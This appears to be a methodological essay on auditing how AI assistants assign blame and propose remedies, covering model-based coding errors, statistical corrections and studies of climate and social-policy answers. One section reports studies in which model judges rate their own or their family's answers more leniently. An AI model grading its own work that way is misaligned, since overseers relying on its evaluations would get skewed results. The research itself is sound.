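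In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) present FRANZ, an audit of how assistants phrase their answers. They put 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries to three open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, and used Llama models to assign about 16 million labels to the 1.1 million answers. The labels recorded, for example, whether an answer took an insider's view of the country, generalised about a group or expressed empathy.

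Two people saw the model's labels for 150 answers per kind of label and judged whether each label was correct. They accepted between 51 and 100 percent, depending on the kind of label. One accepted 75 percent of the "insider" labels and the other accepted all of them. A person who is unsure may well let a label stand, so these figures are probably higher than independent coding would have produced. Pawar and colleagues also tried Gemma as the coder on a test set, and its agreement with Llama was 0.73. They acknowledge that their significance tests hold only for the coder they used.

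They also found that answers written from an insider's view were more often empathetic, but warned that the same model assigned both labels and may have relied on words such as "I" and "we" for both. An audit of attributions has the same weakness if one model codes both causes and remedies. If that model overlooks companies in long answers, it will miss them both as causes of a problem and as parties expected to fix it, making the two roles appear more closely linked than they are.

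### The measles headlines

Ahmed used a language model to sort headlines into four stances: amplifying the risk, assigning blame, reassuring, and neutral information. A headline counted as blame only if it asserted fault, so mentioning a vaccine shortage wasn't enough. Two people coded 153 headlines without seeing each other's labels or the model's, and their kappa was 0.48. A third analyst settled 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's rules. The model had a kappa of 0.89 and an accuracy of 93 percent against the resulting labels, but it missed about 17 percent of the headlines that assigned blame.

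The 0.89 shows that the model and the third analyst applied the same written rules in nearly the same way. An accuracy of 93 percent means about 11 errors. Even if all of them fell among the 67 disputed headlines, the model would still have matched the analyst on 56 of the 67, or 84 percent. The two coders may not have learned the rules well, and the model may have followed them better. Or the rules may force one answer on headlines that people understand in different ways. The 0.89 is compatible with both explanations, but only the first supports the measurement.

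It would help to know the model's kappa with each of the two original coders, and whether the analyst had seen the model's labels, which Ahmed doesn't report. If the model's kappa with each coder were also around 0.48, the model would be behaving like a third coder, and there would be no more reason to trust its labels than theirs. On the simpler question of whether a headline was negative, the model was about level with the two people, with a kappa of 0.75 compared with their 0.78.

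The two coders' kappa of 0.48 is hard to reconcile with 67 disagreements on 153 headlines, which would mean they agreed on 56.2 percent. Two coders who use four categories in the same proportions will agree by chance at least 25 percent of the time, so their kappa can't exceed (0.562 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.42. It could reach 0.48 only if each coder had put nearly half the headlines in a category that the other hardly used.

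The model's figures are consistent with each other and imply chance agreement of about 0.36. With that much chance agreement, the two coders' kappa would be only 0.31. The 67 disagreements may include some about the seven items that Ahmed later dropped from the sample. Either way, the coders agreed too little to support firm conclusions about stance.

Ahmed concludes that blame was rare, at about 9 percent of headlines, and mostly aimed at systems. Of the 37 headlines that the model coded as blame, 32 faulted problems such as lapsed vaccination campaigns and 5 faulted individual politicians. If the model missed 17 percent of the headlines that assigned blame and coded no others as blame by mistake, the true number was about 45, which is still rare. But if all eight missed headlines blamed politicians, the politicians' share would be 29 percent instead of 14. The conclusion about whom the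 newspapers blamed therefore depends on which headlines the model missed.

### Errors that differ by actor

Suppose an assistant blames landlords in 40 percent of its answers and councils in another 40 percent. The blame on landlords is blunt ("greedy landlords"), and the model coder detects 90 percent of it. The blame on councils is indirect ("councils promised faster permits and then let applications gather dust"), and the coder detects 70 percent. If the coder raises no false alarms, the audit will report blame on landlords in 36 percent of answers and on councils in 28 percent. Readers would conclude that the assistant blames landlords more often, when the whole difference arises because the coder misses more of the blame on councils.

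The coder's overall accuracy does not reveal this. The coder makes 200 decisions across 100 answers, one per actor for each answer, and gets 16 wrong, an accuracy of 92 percent.

The same thing can happen between assistants if one writes more bluntly than another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example of three comparisons with measured differences of 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If each of the two shares in a comparison could be wrong by five points, their difference could be wrong by ten, so only the 17-point difference would be sure to keep its direction.

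Researchers can correct for such errors if they know two properties of the coder. Sensitivity is the proportion of blaming answers that the coder marks as blame, and specificity is the proportion of non-blaming answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. The share that the audit observes is a mixture of correct marks and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

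Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected estimate is (0.28 + 1 − 1) / (0.7 + 1 − 1) = 0.40 for councils and 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40 for landlords. The correction works only if it uses a separate sensitivity for each actor. Using the average sensitivity of 0.8 for both would give 0.45 for landlords and 0.35 for councils, increasing the false difference from 0.08 to 0.10.

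*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 other pairs (a specificity of 0.968). With those values, correction raises an observed share of 50 percent to 56 percent, leaves 20 percent unchanged, and lowers 10 percent to 8 percent. Uncorrected shares therefore tend to be too low for common categories and too high for rare ones.

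For rare categories, false alarms can outnumber correct marks. If 3 percent of answers contain blame and the coder has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, it will mark 5.6 percent of answers, and more than half of those marks will be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which only 0.1 percent of the content breaks the rules, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half the marks wrong.

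### Where the correction can go wrong

Researchers can easily overestimate a coder's sensitivity if they oversample the answers it marked as blame. Suppose a coder marks 100 of 1,000 answers as blame, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30. Its sensitivity is 90 / 120, or 75 percent. To get enough blame into the test set, a researcher samples 50 of the marked answers and 50 of the 900 unmarked ones. That sample will contain about 45 correct marks and only one or two missed cases, so the sensitivity will appear to be about 96 percent. Weighting each sampled answer by the number of answers it represents corrects the estimate. Ahmed also oversampled blame, and if the headlines were selected using the model's own labels, the model may have missed more than 17 percent.

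The correction also needs many human-coded answers. With 100 blaming answers, an estimated sensitivity of 70 percent has a margin of error of 9 points. An audit of ten actors and four assistants has 40 combinations, so it would need 4,000 blaming answers to reach even that precision for each. It may be more practical to check first whether sensitivity varies, and to combine the actors for which it seems about the same.

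A corrected estimate can depend more on whose codes the researcher treats as correct than on the correction formula. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a model coded Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and put 23.3 percent in the "educational" category. Correcting this share against the adjudicated human labels gives 19.5 percent. Correcting it against the first annotator's labels alone gives 12.7 percent, and against the second's alone 24.0 percent. An auditor whose human coders disagree about blame should report the corrected share for each coder as well as for the adjudicated labels.

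### Combining a few human codes with many model codes

Another method corrects the overall percentage without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the model codes 28 percent of 10,000 answers as blaming councils. People then code a random 500 of the 10,000 and find blame on councils in 41 percent, compared with the model's 29 percent for the same 500. The researcher adds the 12-point difference to the original 28 percent and reports 40 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this estimator, called prediction-powered inference, with the Rogan–Gladen formula and several refinements.

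If the answers are independent, the 500 human codes alone would have a margin of error of 4.3 points. Adding the model's codes reduces it to about 3.0, roughly what 1,000 human codes would achieve. The gain depends on how closely the model's codes match the human codes. If they often differed, the model's codes would add little precision, but they would not bias the result, because the correction comes from a random sample.

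The researcher has to make this correction separately for each assistant before comparing their shares, because correcting only the pooled total would leave the error in those shares.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes the result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often using a model as a coder leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks that already had human labels, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. An auditor who asks whether one assistant blames landlords more often than another is testing the same kind of hypothesis.

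GPT-4o had the lowest error rate, 31 percent when averaged over the two kinds of hypothesis. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26 percent of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, its labels did not show it 32 percent of the time and reversed it 4 percent of the time. The smallest models reached 50 percent, about the same as random labels (53 percent), and some models exceeded 65 percent on frame classification.

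These models are old, and the test was strict. It counted a result that moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimate had hardly changed. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained frequent far from it. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41 to 77 percent on average, depending on the model.

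A researcher could have obtained a significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed none, just by choosing among the models and prompts. With only the seven best models, it was still 70 percent. Adding examples or detail to the prompt hardly predicted whether a conclusion would be right, but rewording could matter a great deal in a particular case. In *Decoding News Narratives*, Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024) asked GPT-4 whether headlines were framed, and a different wording of the question cut its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 65 to 47. GPT-4 also tended to mistake emotional language for framing. A model that makes this kind of error might record blame in "families are being crushed by rents", even though no one is named as responsible.

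An auditor should therefore choose and record the model and prompt before seeing any results. Ideally, the auditor should also repeat the whole analysis with two or three other models and several paraphrases of the prompt. If councils get more blame than landlords with one coder and less with another, the audit hasn't established which the assistant blames more.

High agreement between human coders does not replace these checks. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from model labels. However, they had removed the texts on which people disagreed, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

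They also tested ways of combining human and model labels. One, confidence-driven inference, has people label more of the texts that the model has probably miscoded and adjusts the estimate for this selection. With as few as 100 human labels, it reduced false findings to the 5 percent that a significance test allows. But corrections of this kind missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than mixing the two sets of labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20 percent.

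This differs from the example of the councils, in which the model's codes were as useful as another 500 human ones, because the model in that example erred in only 12 percent of answers. Many of the models that Baumann and colleagues tested were much worse. An auditor with one main comparison to make should consider having people code 1,000 randomly chosen answers and not using a model coder. A model coder is more useful for an audit that covers dozens of problems and actors, because 1,000 answers would include only a handful for each.

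### Models that code their own answers

In an audit of assistants, the model that codes an answer may also have written it. Most research on this problem concerns models that grade quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest to codebook coding. In that study, 12 models answered yes/no questions about texts, including some they had written. One test used questions that a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas. The researchers measured how often a model wrongly passed a failing text, then divided the rate for its own texts by the rate for texts from unrelated models.

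The ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 models, with a maximum of 1.47, but it was statistically significant for only two. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, although the model made few errors of any kind. On more subjective questions about medical advice, with a panel of five models as the reference, six models were significantly more lenient with their own answers and four were significantly stricter.

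Other recent studies also disagree about whether models favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own, nine disfavoured their own and three did neither. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026) found that models generally preferred text written by models, but detected no additional preference for their own.

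Two studies from November 2026 did find that models judging text favor their own output or that of their model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside models ranked the same answers. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments, yet Qwen placed them higher than the outside models did. Hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared each judge with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and found a preference for the judge's own model or family in most pairings.

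Part of the disagreement may come from how bias is measured. A model that ranks its own answer higher than other models do might be biased, but it might also be applying the same idea of good medical advice that shaped its answer. Comparing its judgments with human labels or verifiable facts gives more convincing evidence. Even then, the direction of the bias varies by model, so an auditor can't assume that a coder will be lenient with its own answers.

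It is also unclear what leniency would mean for attributions, because recording that an answer blames landlords neither praises nor criticises the answer. A more likely risk is that a model codes its own habitual phrases as neutral description. If Claude often writes that governments "have been slow to act", a Claude coder might record only a cause where a different coder would record blame. None of these studies tested for this. In FRANZ, the Llama coder found that Llama's answers contained the least generalising and the fewest human-like expressions. That may be true, but a coder that failed to detect its own habits would report the same result.

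Coding each assistant's answers only with models from other families would avoid the problem, but each assistant would then have a different set of coders, with different errors. It is better to have two or three coders from different families code every answer. For each assistant in turn, the auditor can then drop the coder from its family and check whether the order of the assistants changes. A majority vote also helps, though in tests by Pombal and colleagues a panel of five families reduced the bias without removing it. The human-coded sample gives the most direct check. If a coder's sensitivity to blame in that sample is 85 percent for other assistants' answers and 65 percent for its own, the auditor can correct for the difference without knowing why it arises.

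## What audits have found about blamed actors and favoured remedies

Nobody seems to have coded a large sample of assistants' answers statement by statement and reported whom they blame. Existing audits use quicker measures, such as word counts, keywords, budget shares and survey items. The most detailed audits concern the environment, but research is thin even there. For *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched an academic database for publications on climate change, AI and communication. They found 976 and judged 57 relevant, including work on how journalists, companies and campaigners use AI. Their search required the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would have missed papers that refer only to language models or chatbots.

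### Governments, businesses and investors

The audit that comes closest to measuring blame is *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* by van der Ven and colleagues, in *Environmental Research Letters*. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), the team wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions of environmental problems. Three researchers separately put these prompts to four chatbots about nine problems, including climate change, air pollution, soil erosion and the decline of fisheries, which produced 1,512 answers. The team coded the answers for kinds of bias known from earlier studies and counted how often particular words appeared.

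The counts of actors come from three of the prompts: who causes the problem, who is most responsible for it, and "can you be more specific and name some names". If each researcher put all three to every chatbot about every problem, the counts cover 324 answers. The chatbots held governments most responsible, gave businesses some responsibility, and overlooked investors and finance. Their solutions also stressed governments and public policy, and rarely mentioned businesses or investors.

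In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven wrote that the chatbots were far more likely to blame governments than businesses or financial organisations. But a word count can't show blame. An answer about fisheries might include "governments subsidise fleets that are already too large", "governments have signed treaties to protect fish stocks" and "governments should enforce quotas". Each sentence adds one to the count for governments, but governments are a cause only in the first, and none is a plain accusation of wrongdoing. By contrast, Yu and colleagues told the raters of their stories to consider whether an actor had contributed to the outcome, could have acted otherwise, had the relevant knowledge or control, and had a duty.

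Counting single words also tends to rank governments above businesses, because writers have few other words for governments but many for businesses, such as "companies", "corporations", "firms", "industry", "producers", "airlines" and "carmakers". If an answer mentions governments four times and five kinds of company once each, the count puts governments first, although businesses get more mentions.

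The request to name names probably makes this worse. A chatbot that replies "ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell" has blamed businesses without using any general word for them, and one that replies "China, the United States and India" may mean governments or whole economies. The request is still useful, because an auditor could code the answers before and after it separately to see how specific an assistant is by default and whether it can be more specific when a user insists.

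All three prompts also make the chatbot name somebody, as "who" questions do. In an informal test for Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, several chatbots listed greenhouse gas emissions and the burning of fossil fuels as the main causes of climate change, neither of which identifies an actor. So a chatbot that mentions governments most often when asked "who" may not blame anyone when asked "why".

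The near-absence of investors is harder to explain by word choice, because there are few other terms for them and a count close to zero leaves little to misclassify. It may partly reflect which problems were chosen. Finance plays an obvious part in climate change, through loans to oil companies, but a much less direct one in soil erosion.

The four chatbots were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2, which OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced. Van der Ven and colleagues found the newer model from each company as biased as the older one, but they compared only neighbouring generations of early chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the counts on current models, so the ranking of governments, businesses and investors is a finding about those early chatbots.

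### Small steps and missing terms

Van der Ven and colleagues found that the chatbots tended to suggest incremental changes, especially public awareness, education and sustainable technology. According to UBC Magazine, the chatbots avoided suggesting that societies dismantle colonialism or rethink endless economic growth, and nearly all their answers lacked the term "environmental justice". The absence of the term is weaker evidence than the absence of those remedies, because an answer can state that poor districts get the dirtiest air without using the term.

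Earth Hero reports much the same remedies: renewable energy, energy efficiency, electric transport and carbon capture. It criticises the chatbots because none directly addressed the need to nearly halve emissions by 2030. That criticism is about speed and scale, which a list of remedies doesn't record. "Expand renewable energy" and "replace every coal plant within eight years" would both count as renewable energy, though only the first is a small step. An auditor who wants to call an assistant's remedies incremental therefore needs to record how much change each one would require. That record wouldn't settle whether incremental remedies are a fault.

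### Comparing base models with assistants

Peter and colleagues measured which remedies become more or less common when developers turn a base model into an assistant. They used eight families of open models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 3. From each family they took a base model with roughly 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the post-trained version of about the same size, and a larger post-trained version. They added four fast models from large developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) and ClimateGPT, a model trained to answer questions about climate. That makes 29 models. The procedure ran as follows:

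1. The researchers built their 64 one-sentence requests for a climate solution by combining four adjectives, four nouns and four goals.
2. With 50 answers to each wording from each model, they collected 92,800 answers.
3. GPT-5 mini extracted keywords of one to four words from every answer. On 195 answers that the researchers had annotated by hand, it found 94 percent of the keywords.
4. Software sorted 12,000 of the keywords into clusters, which the researchers corrected and named. This produced 48 topics.
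5. Software assigned each remaining keyword to a topic by looking at the 20 labelled keywords closest to it in meaning. The researchers checked a sample and agreed with nearly nine in ten of the assignments.
6. For each topic, a mixed model estimated how post-training changed the chance that an answer would mention it.

Renewable energy rose more than almost any other topic. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all fell. The four fast models mostly showed the same pattern more strongly, but they mentioned carbon pricing and nuclear power more than the older post-trained models did.

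The researchers also tried to get more varied answers from the fast models by asking for 15 ideas, telling the model to make them bolder and more different from each other, and then asking for the one-sentence answer. The models defaulted to renewable energy less often, but they still almost never suggested alternative economic systems, and they suggested clean transport less often than before. ClimateGPT kept more of the base models' variety.

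### Forty-five times the odds

The study's figure of about 44.7 does not mean that renewable energy is that many times more likely to appear in a large post-trained model's answers than in a small base model's.

The statistical model works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The estimated effect for renewable energy was 3.8 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds by e^3.8, or 44.7. A topic that appears in 10 percent of answers has odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying 0.11 by 44.7 gives odds of about 5, or a share of about 83 percent. The topic therefore becomes roughly eight times as likely to appear, even though its odds grow about 45-fold.

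How much more likely it becomes depends on where it started:

| Share of base models' answers | Share after the odds grow 44.7 times | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 31 |
| 10% | 83% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 98% | 2.0 |

A topic could become 44.7 times as likely only if base models mentioned it in at most 2.2 percent of their answers, because no share can exceed 100 percent. Renewable energy is such an obvious answer to a question about climate change that base models surely mentioned it more often than that.

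The misreading matters less for topics that fell. Peter and colleagues give an effect of −2.0 for nuclear energy, which multiplies the odds by 0.135. A topic that started at 10 percent would drop to 1.5 percent, which is close to 0.135 times its old share, but one that started at 50 percent would drop to 12 percent, or about a quarter of its old share. Publishing the old and new shares beside each odds ratio would prevent both misreadings.

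The 3.8 also reflects both size and post-training, because the large models differ from the small base models in both. The statistical model lets families differ in how often they mention a topic but assumes that post-training has the same effect in all of them. This probably makes the uncertainty ranges too narrow, because the tens of thousands of answers cover only eight pairs of a base model and its post-trained counterpart.

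### What rose and what fell

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the shift towards renewable energy is large, but post-training may not have caused all of it, because the two kinds of model received different prompts. Assistants received an instruction ("In a sentence, describe..."), while base models received an opening to continue, which began "If I had to describe" and ended "I would write the following". A personal opinion is a natural way to continue that opening. One base model praised a vegan diet over three sentences, and another wrote that solving the economic system would solve the climate problem. Some of the shift may therefore come from comparing opinion pieces with reference answers.

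Every wording also contained the word "concrete". Post-trained models follow instructions better than base models, so the word may lead them to favour concrete solutions such as "install solar panels" over abstract ones such as "change the economic system". One post-trained model interpreted the word as the building material and recommended a building of reinforced concrete. Running the 64 wordings again without "concrete" would show how much of the fall in social and political approaches remains.

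Judging by their keywords, the topics differ less politically than their names suggest. The most common keywords under "alternative economic system" include green finance and diversifying economies, which are mainstream policies. "Collective action" and "political will" fall under social and political approaches, while "government action" and "policy changes" fall under two other topics. So a decline in one of these topics doesn't mean that the models stopped recommending political remedies. The answers were also only one sentence long, so they can't show what a full answer would leave out.

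The researchers repeated the exercise with poverty and homelessness, comparing the eight base models with the eight large post-trained ones. They collected 51,200 answers and sorted the keywords into 64 topics. The table converts four of the effects into shares, using a hypothetical baseline in which base models mention the topic in 10 percent of answers.

| Topic | Effect (log-odds) | Share if the base models' share is 10% |
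|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 75% |
| Reskilling | 2.4 | 55% |
| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.4% |

The rise of universal basic income doesn't fit the idea that assistants prefer cautious remedies, since paying everyone an income would be a very large reform. The wording of the prompts may have contributed to this rise. One of the four goals in the prompts was to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", which nearly defines a basic income, and another was to ensure that everyone has basic financial security.

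The landlord reform topic covers keywords such as amending landlord laws and abolishing landlordism. Rent control and protection from eviction are separate topics, so a model could stop proposing landlord reform and still recommend the other two. To judge whether assistants are lenient towards landlords, an auditor would have to combine every remedy that restricts what landlords may do. Keywords also don't record who is supposed to act. For example, "reskilling" might mean that governments should pay for courses or that poor people should take them.

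### Dividing a social budget

A model dividing a budget has to rank remedies, because money spent on one can't be spent on another. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). Each prompt listed 12 areas with 72 sub-categories and described the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment and the housing crisis in Spain, or ageing and refugee integration in Germany. Six runs per model and country gave 48 budgets.

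Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared these budgets with approximate figures for European social spending. The models gave pensions about a third of their real share and housing about four times its share. The researchers conclude that the models reflect public debate rather than government spending, since the housing crisis gets more attention than pensions in that debate.

A model that doesn't know how to divide the money might spread it fairly evenly over the lines of the form, which would produce much of the same pattern. The table compares the models' averages with an equal split across all 72 sub-categories. Its pension and housing averages are for Spain; the German averages were 14.1 percent for pensions and 8.2 percent for housing.

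| Area | Sub-categories | Share if all 72 got the same | Models' average | European reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 6.9% | 15.3% | 40–45% |
| Health | 11 | 15.3% | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1–3% |
| Children and family | 6 | 8.3% | 5.9% | 8–10% |

Housing, the most "over-funded" area, got slightly less than an even split across the form's lines. In Spain, GPT-4o's share for pensions, 7.9 percent, is also close to an even split, but Claude's, 25.6 percent, is far above it, so the form can't explain everything. Merging the seven housing lines into two would show whether the number of lines affects housing's share.

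Another problem with the comparison to real spending is that the European figures leave almost nothing for education, justice or the environment, which the models had to fund from the same budget. When only the five areas in the table are compared, pensions get about 26 percent of the models' money and 49 percent of the reference. The gap for pensions then shrinks from a factor of nearly three to about two, while the gap for housing grows from about four to about six.

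The significance tests are also wrong. The statistic used to compare two models counts the pairs of runs in which the first model gave more than the second, so with six runs each it can't exceed 36. For pensions in Spain, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report 555 for Claude against GPT-4o. They seem to have treated every sub-category in every run as a separate observation, although the amounts within one budget depend on each other. This difference hardly needs a test, since Claude's six Spanish budgets all gave pensions between about 24 and 26 percent, while GPT-4o averaged 7.9 percent.

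They also found that Claude and DeepSeek divided the money most similarly, with a correlation of 0.99 across the sub-categories in Spain, and concluded that a model's country of origin doesn't predict its priorities. But a high correlation shows that two models favour the same items, even if the amounts differ. DeepSeek gave Spanish pensions 16.4 percent, 9 points less than Claude did. One Chinese model is also too few to support much of a conclusion about countries of origin.

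Only Claude changed its budget noticeably between the countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced nearly the same budget for both, even though the prompts described different problems. If a model's remedies hardly change with the problem described, they are probably defaults and should also appear in its answers about other countries.

In this exercise the state pays for everything, so the budgets show which remedies a model would fund but not whether it would assign responsibility for them to companies, families or governments. Setting a budget also differs from giving advice. Governments owe most pensions by law, and a model that allocates less to them may be ignoring that obligation or may have treated the task as setting a budget from scratch.

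### A survey of environmental attitudes

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models questions from a German government survey that 2,552 people answered in 2024. Seven statements measured emotional reactions, such as worry about what people are leaving to future generations. Ten measured beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits that the industrialised world has already reached. The models had to choose from fixed answers without explanation, and the researchers turned the choices into two scores from 0 to 10.

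Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. The differences are modest, since 22 models fell within one standard deviation of the German average. The researchers found no systematic link between the scores and a model's size, release date or country of origin.

Models that agreed with green statements didn't always favour expensive remedies. When asked what emitting a ton of carbon dioxide should cost, most gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. The researchers warn against reading much into these prices, because the models handled large numbers badly. The same model's valuation of preserving ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude when it was asked to answer in trillions instead of billions.

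The other remedies in the survey are changes a person can make to how they heat their home, travel and eat. Following the models' recommendations would cut a person's carbon dioxide emissions by anywhere from less than one ton to about five tons a year. A high score can't show that a model holds individuals responsible for climate change, because the questions didn't include regulating companies or passing laws as options.

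In their discussion, Kunkel and colleagues suggest that chatbots might favour individual over corporate or structural responsibility, citing van der Ven and colleagues' finding that chatbots rarely held investors accountable. But those chatbots named government most often, and leaving out investors is compatible with blaming individuals, governments or nobody. Supporting the inference would require a count of how often the chatbots named individuals.

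In a test of three models, the scores also changed when users introduced themselves by a role, such as chief financial officer or environmental campaigner. With the two scores treated as coordinates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 1.93 points on average from its usual position, Grok 4.1 moved 1.63 and GPT-5.2 moved 0.74. The shifts for Claude and Grok are large compared with the differences between most models, which all score between about 6 and 10 on each scale. A ranking of models by greenness could therefore change if the users were different.

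### Blame in other fields

Audits outside environmental policy mostly keep a situation the same and change who is in it. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and varied the gender of the poster and of the person affected. In four models, changing a gender altered only a minority of verdicts, but the changes consistently favoured women. The poster's odds of blame fell by 9 to 52 percent when the poster was a woman, and were multiplied by 2.7 to 9.2 when the person affected was.

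Sharma and colleagues correctly describe these effects as changes in odds. In a matched design like theirs, the ratio can be as high as 9.2 even when few verdicts change. If 92 verdicts in 1,000 pairs switch to blaming the poster and 10 switch the other way, the ratio of switches is 9.2, but the share of posters blamed rises by only 8.2 percentage points. The more important finding for audits of social problems is that blame depended more on who was harmed than on who was judged. An assistant might similarly blame landlords more readily when the evicted tenant in the question is a woman.

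*Talent or Luck?* (2025) had models explain a person's success or failure by effort, ability, luck or the difficulty of the task. They tended to credit people for success and attribute failure to circumstances. But when the scenario included a second person, all three models attributed failure more often to the person who failed. An assistant might likewise blame an evicted tenant more when a user compares them with a neighbour who wasn't evicted. None of the four options covers schools, employers or governments, so a model that rejected individual explanations could only choose bad luck or a hard task.

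Health audits have the same difficulty separating people from their circumstances. In *Same child, different risk*, seven models compared pairs of otherwise equal children, one from a poor family and one from a rich family, and rated the poor child at higher risk of obesity in 40 of 42 decisions. The researchers call this defensible because the link between poverty and childhood obesity is well established. They worry that the models may treat the higher risk as a fixed trait of poor children rather than a result of conditions that policy could change. The ratings can't settle this, because a model would pick the same child whether it attributed the risk to the price of fresh food or to careless parents.

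When models describe political violence, the main risk may be that they stop assigning blame if the user asks for balance. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested how models handle documented atrocities. Most configurations failed in 13 to 20 percent of ordinary cases. When users added phrases such as "give me both sides", the failure rate rose to between 87 and 100 percent in the five most affected configurations. In one request, the user asks for a summary that replaces the word "genocide" with "the Srebrenica events". A summary written this way leaves out the crime and probably the people who committed it.

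*Poli-Bias* (2026) counts agentless wording as a bias in its own right, as when a model writes "violations occurred" instead of "forces committed violations". Its prompts put many pairs of countries into the same 61 templates, so an auditor can see whether a model names the perpetrator for one country but not for another. The same design would work for economic problems, comparing "companies raised prices" with "prices rose".

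Auditors need to choose economic claims with some care. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) treats a causal claim as ideologically contested only if the divide between government intervention and free markets leads directly to disagreement about the direction of the effect. A controversial topic or a result that one side dislikes isn't enough. The claim that rent caps reduce building would probably qualify, but the claim that an influx of workers raises rents probably wouldn't, even though people argue about what to do about it.

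### Agreement between the studies

Models from different developers tend to lean in the same direction. Van der Ven and colleagues found similar gaps in two companies' chatbots. Peter and colleagues found similar shifts across their open models and, for the most part, in the four fast ones. All four models in the budget study gave too little to pensions and too much to housing by European standards, and most models in the German survey were greener than the public.

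This resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks, because each study gave all its models the same task. If a form has seven lines for housing, or a prompt asks for something "concrete", every model will respond to that feature. The models also differ considerably in degree. Claude gave Spanish pensions more than three times as much as GPT-4o did, so an auditor can't use one model to represent the others.

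Van der Ven and colleagues asked early chatbots about nine problems, while Peter and colleagues gave one-sentence requests to much newer models. Both found that technology and familiar policies come up often and that changes to the economic system rarely do, and this agreement is more convincing because the prompts differed. Basic income and carbon pricing would still be major reforms, so "cautious" doesn't quite describe the pattern. Models also don't favour every technical fix, since the open models mentioned nuclear energy less often after post-training.

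None of the later studies of environmental and social policy counted which actors the models name as causes. The evidence that assistants mostly name governments and overlook investors therefore still comes from the four early chatbots.

The studies are also consistent with models accepting ideas that they don't volunteer. Most models in the German survey scored high on a scale that includes a statement about the limits to growth, but the early chatbots avoided questioning growth when they proposed remedies. These were different models, and a high average score doesn't prove agreement with every statement. An auditor could test this by asking an assistant what should be done about high rents and then, in a new conversation, whether governments should restrict home purchases by investors. If the assistant usually supports the restriction but almost never suggests it, users will rarely hear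 about it unless they already know to ask.

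## Deciding what counts as a skewed attribution

Suppose an audit finds that 30 percent of an assistant's causal statements about high rents name landlords. To judge whether that share is biased, the auditor needs a reference standard, meaning a pattern of attributions to compare the answers with. The choice of standard can decide the result. The figures in this table are invented.

| Reference standard | Landlords' share | The assistant's 30 percent is |
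|---|---|---|
| A national survey | 55% | 25 points lower |
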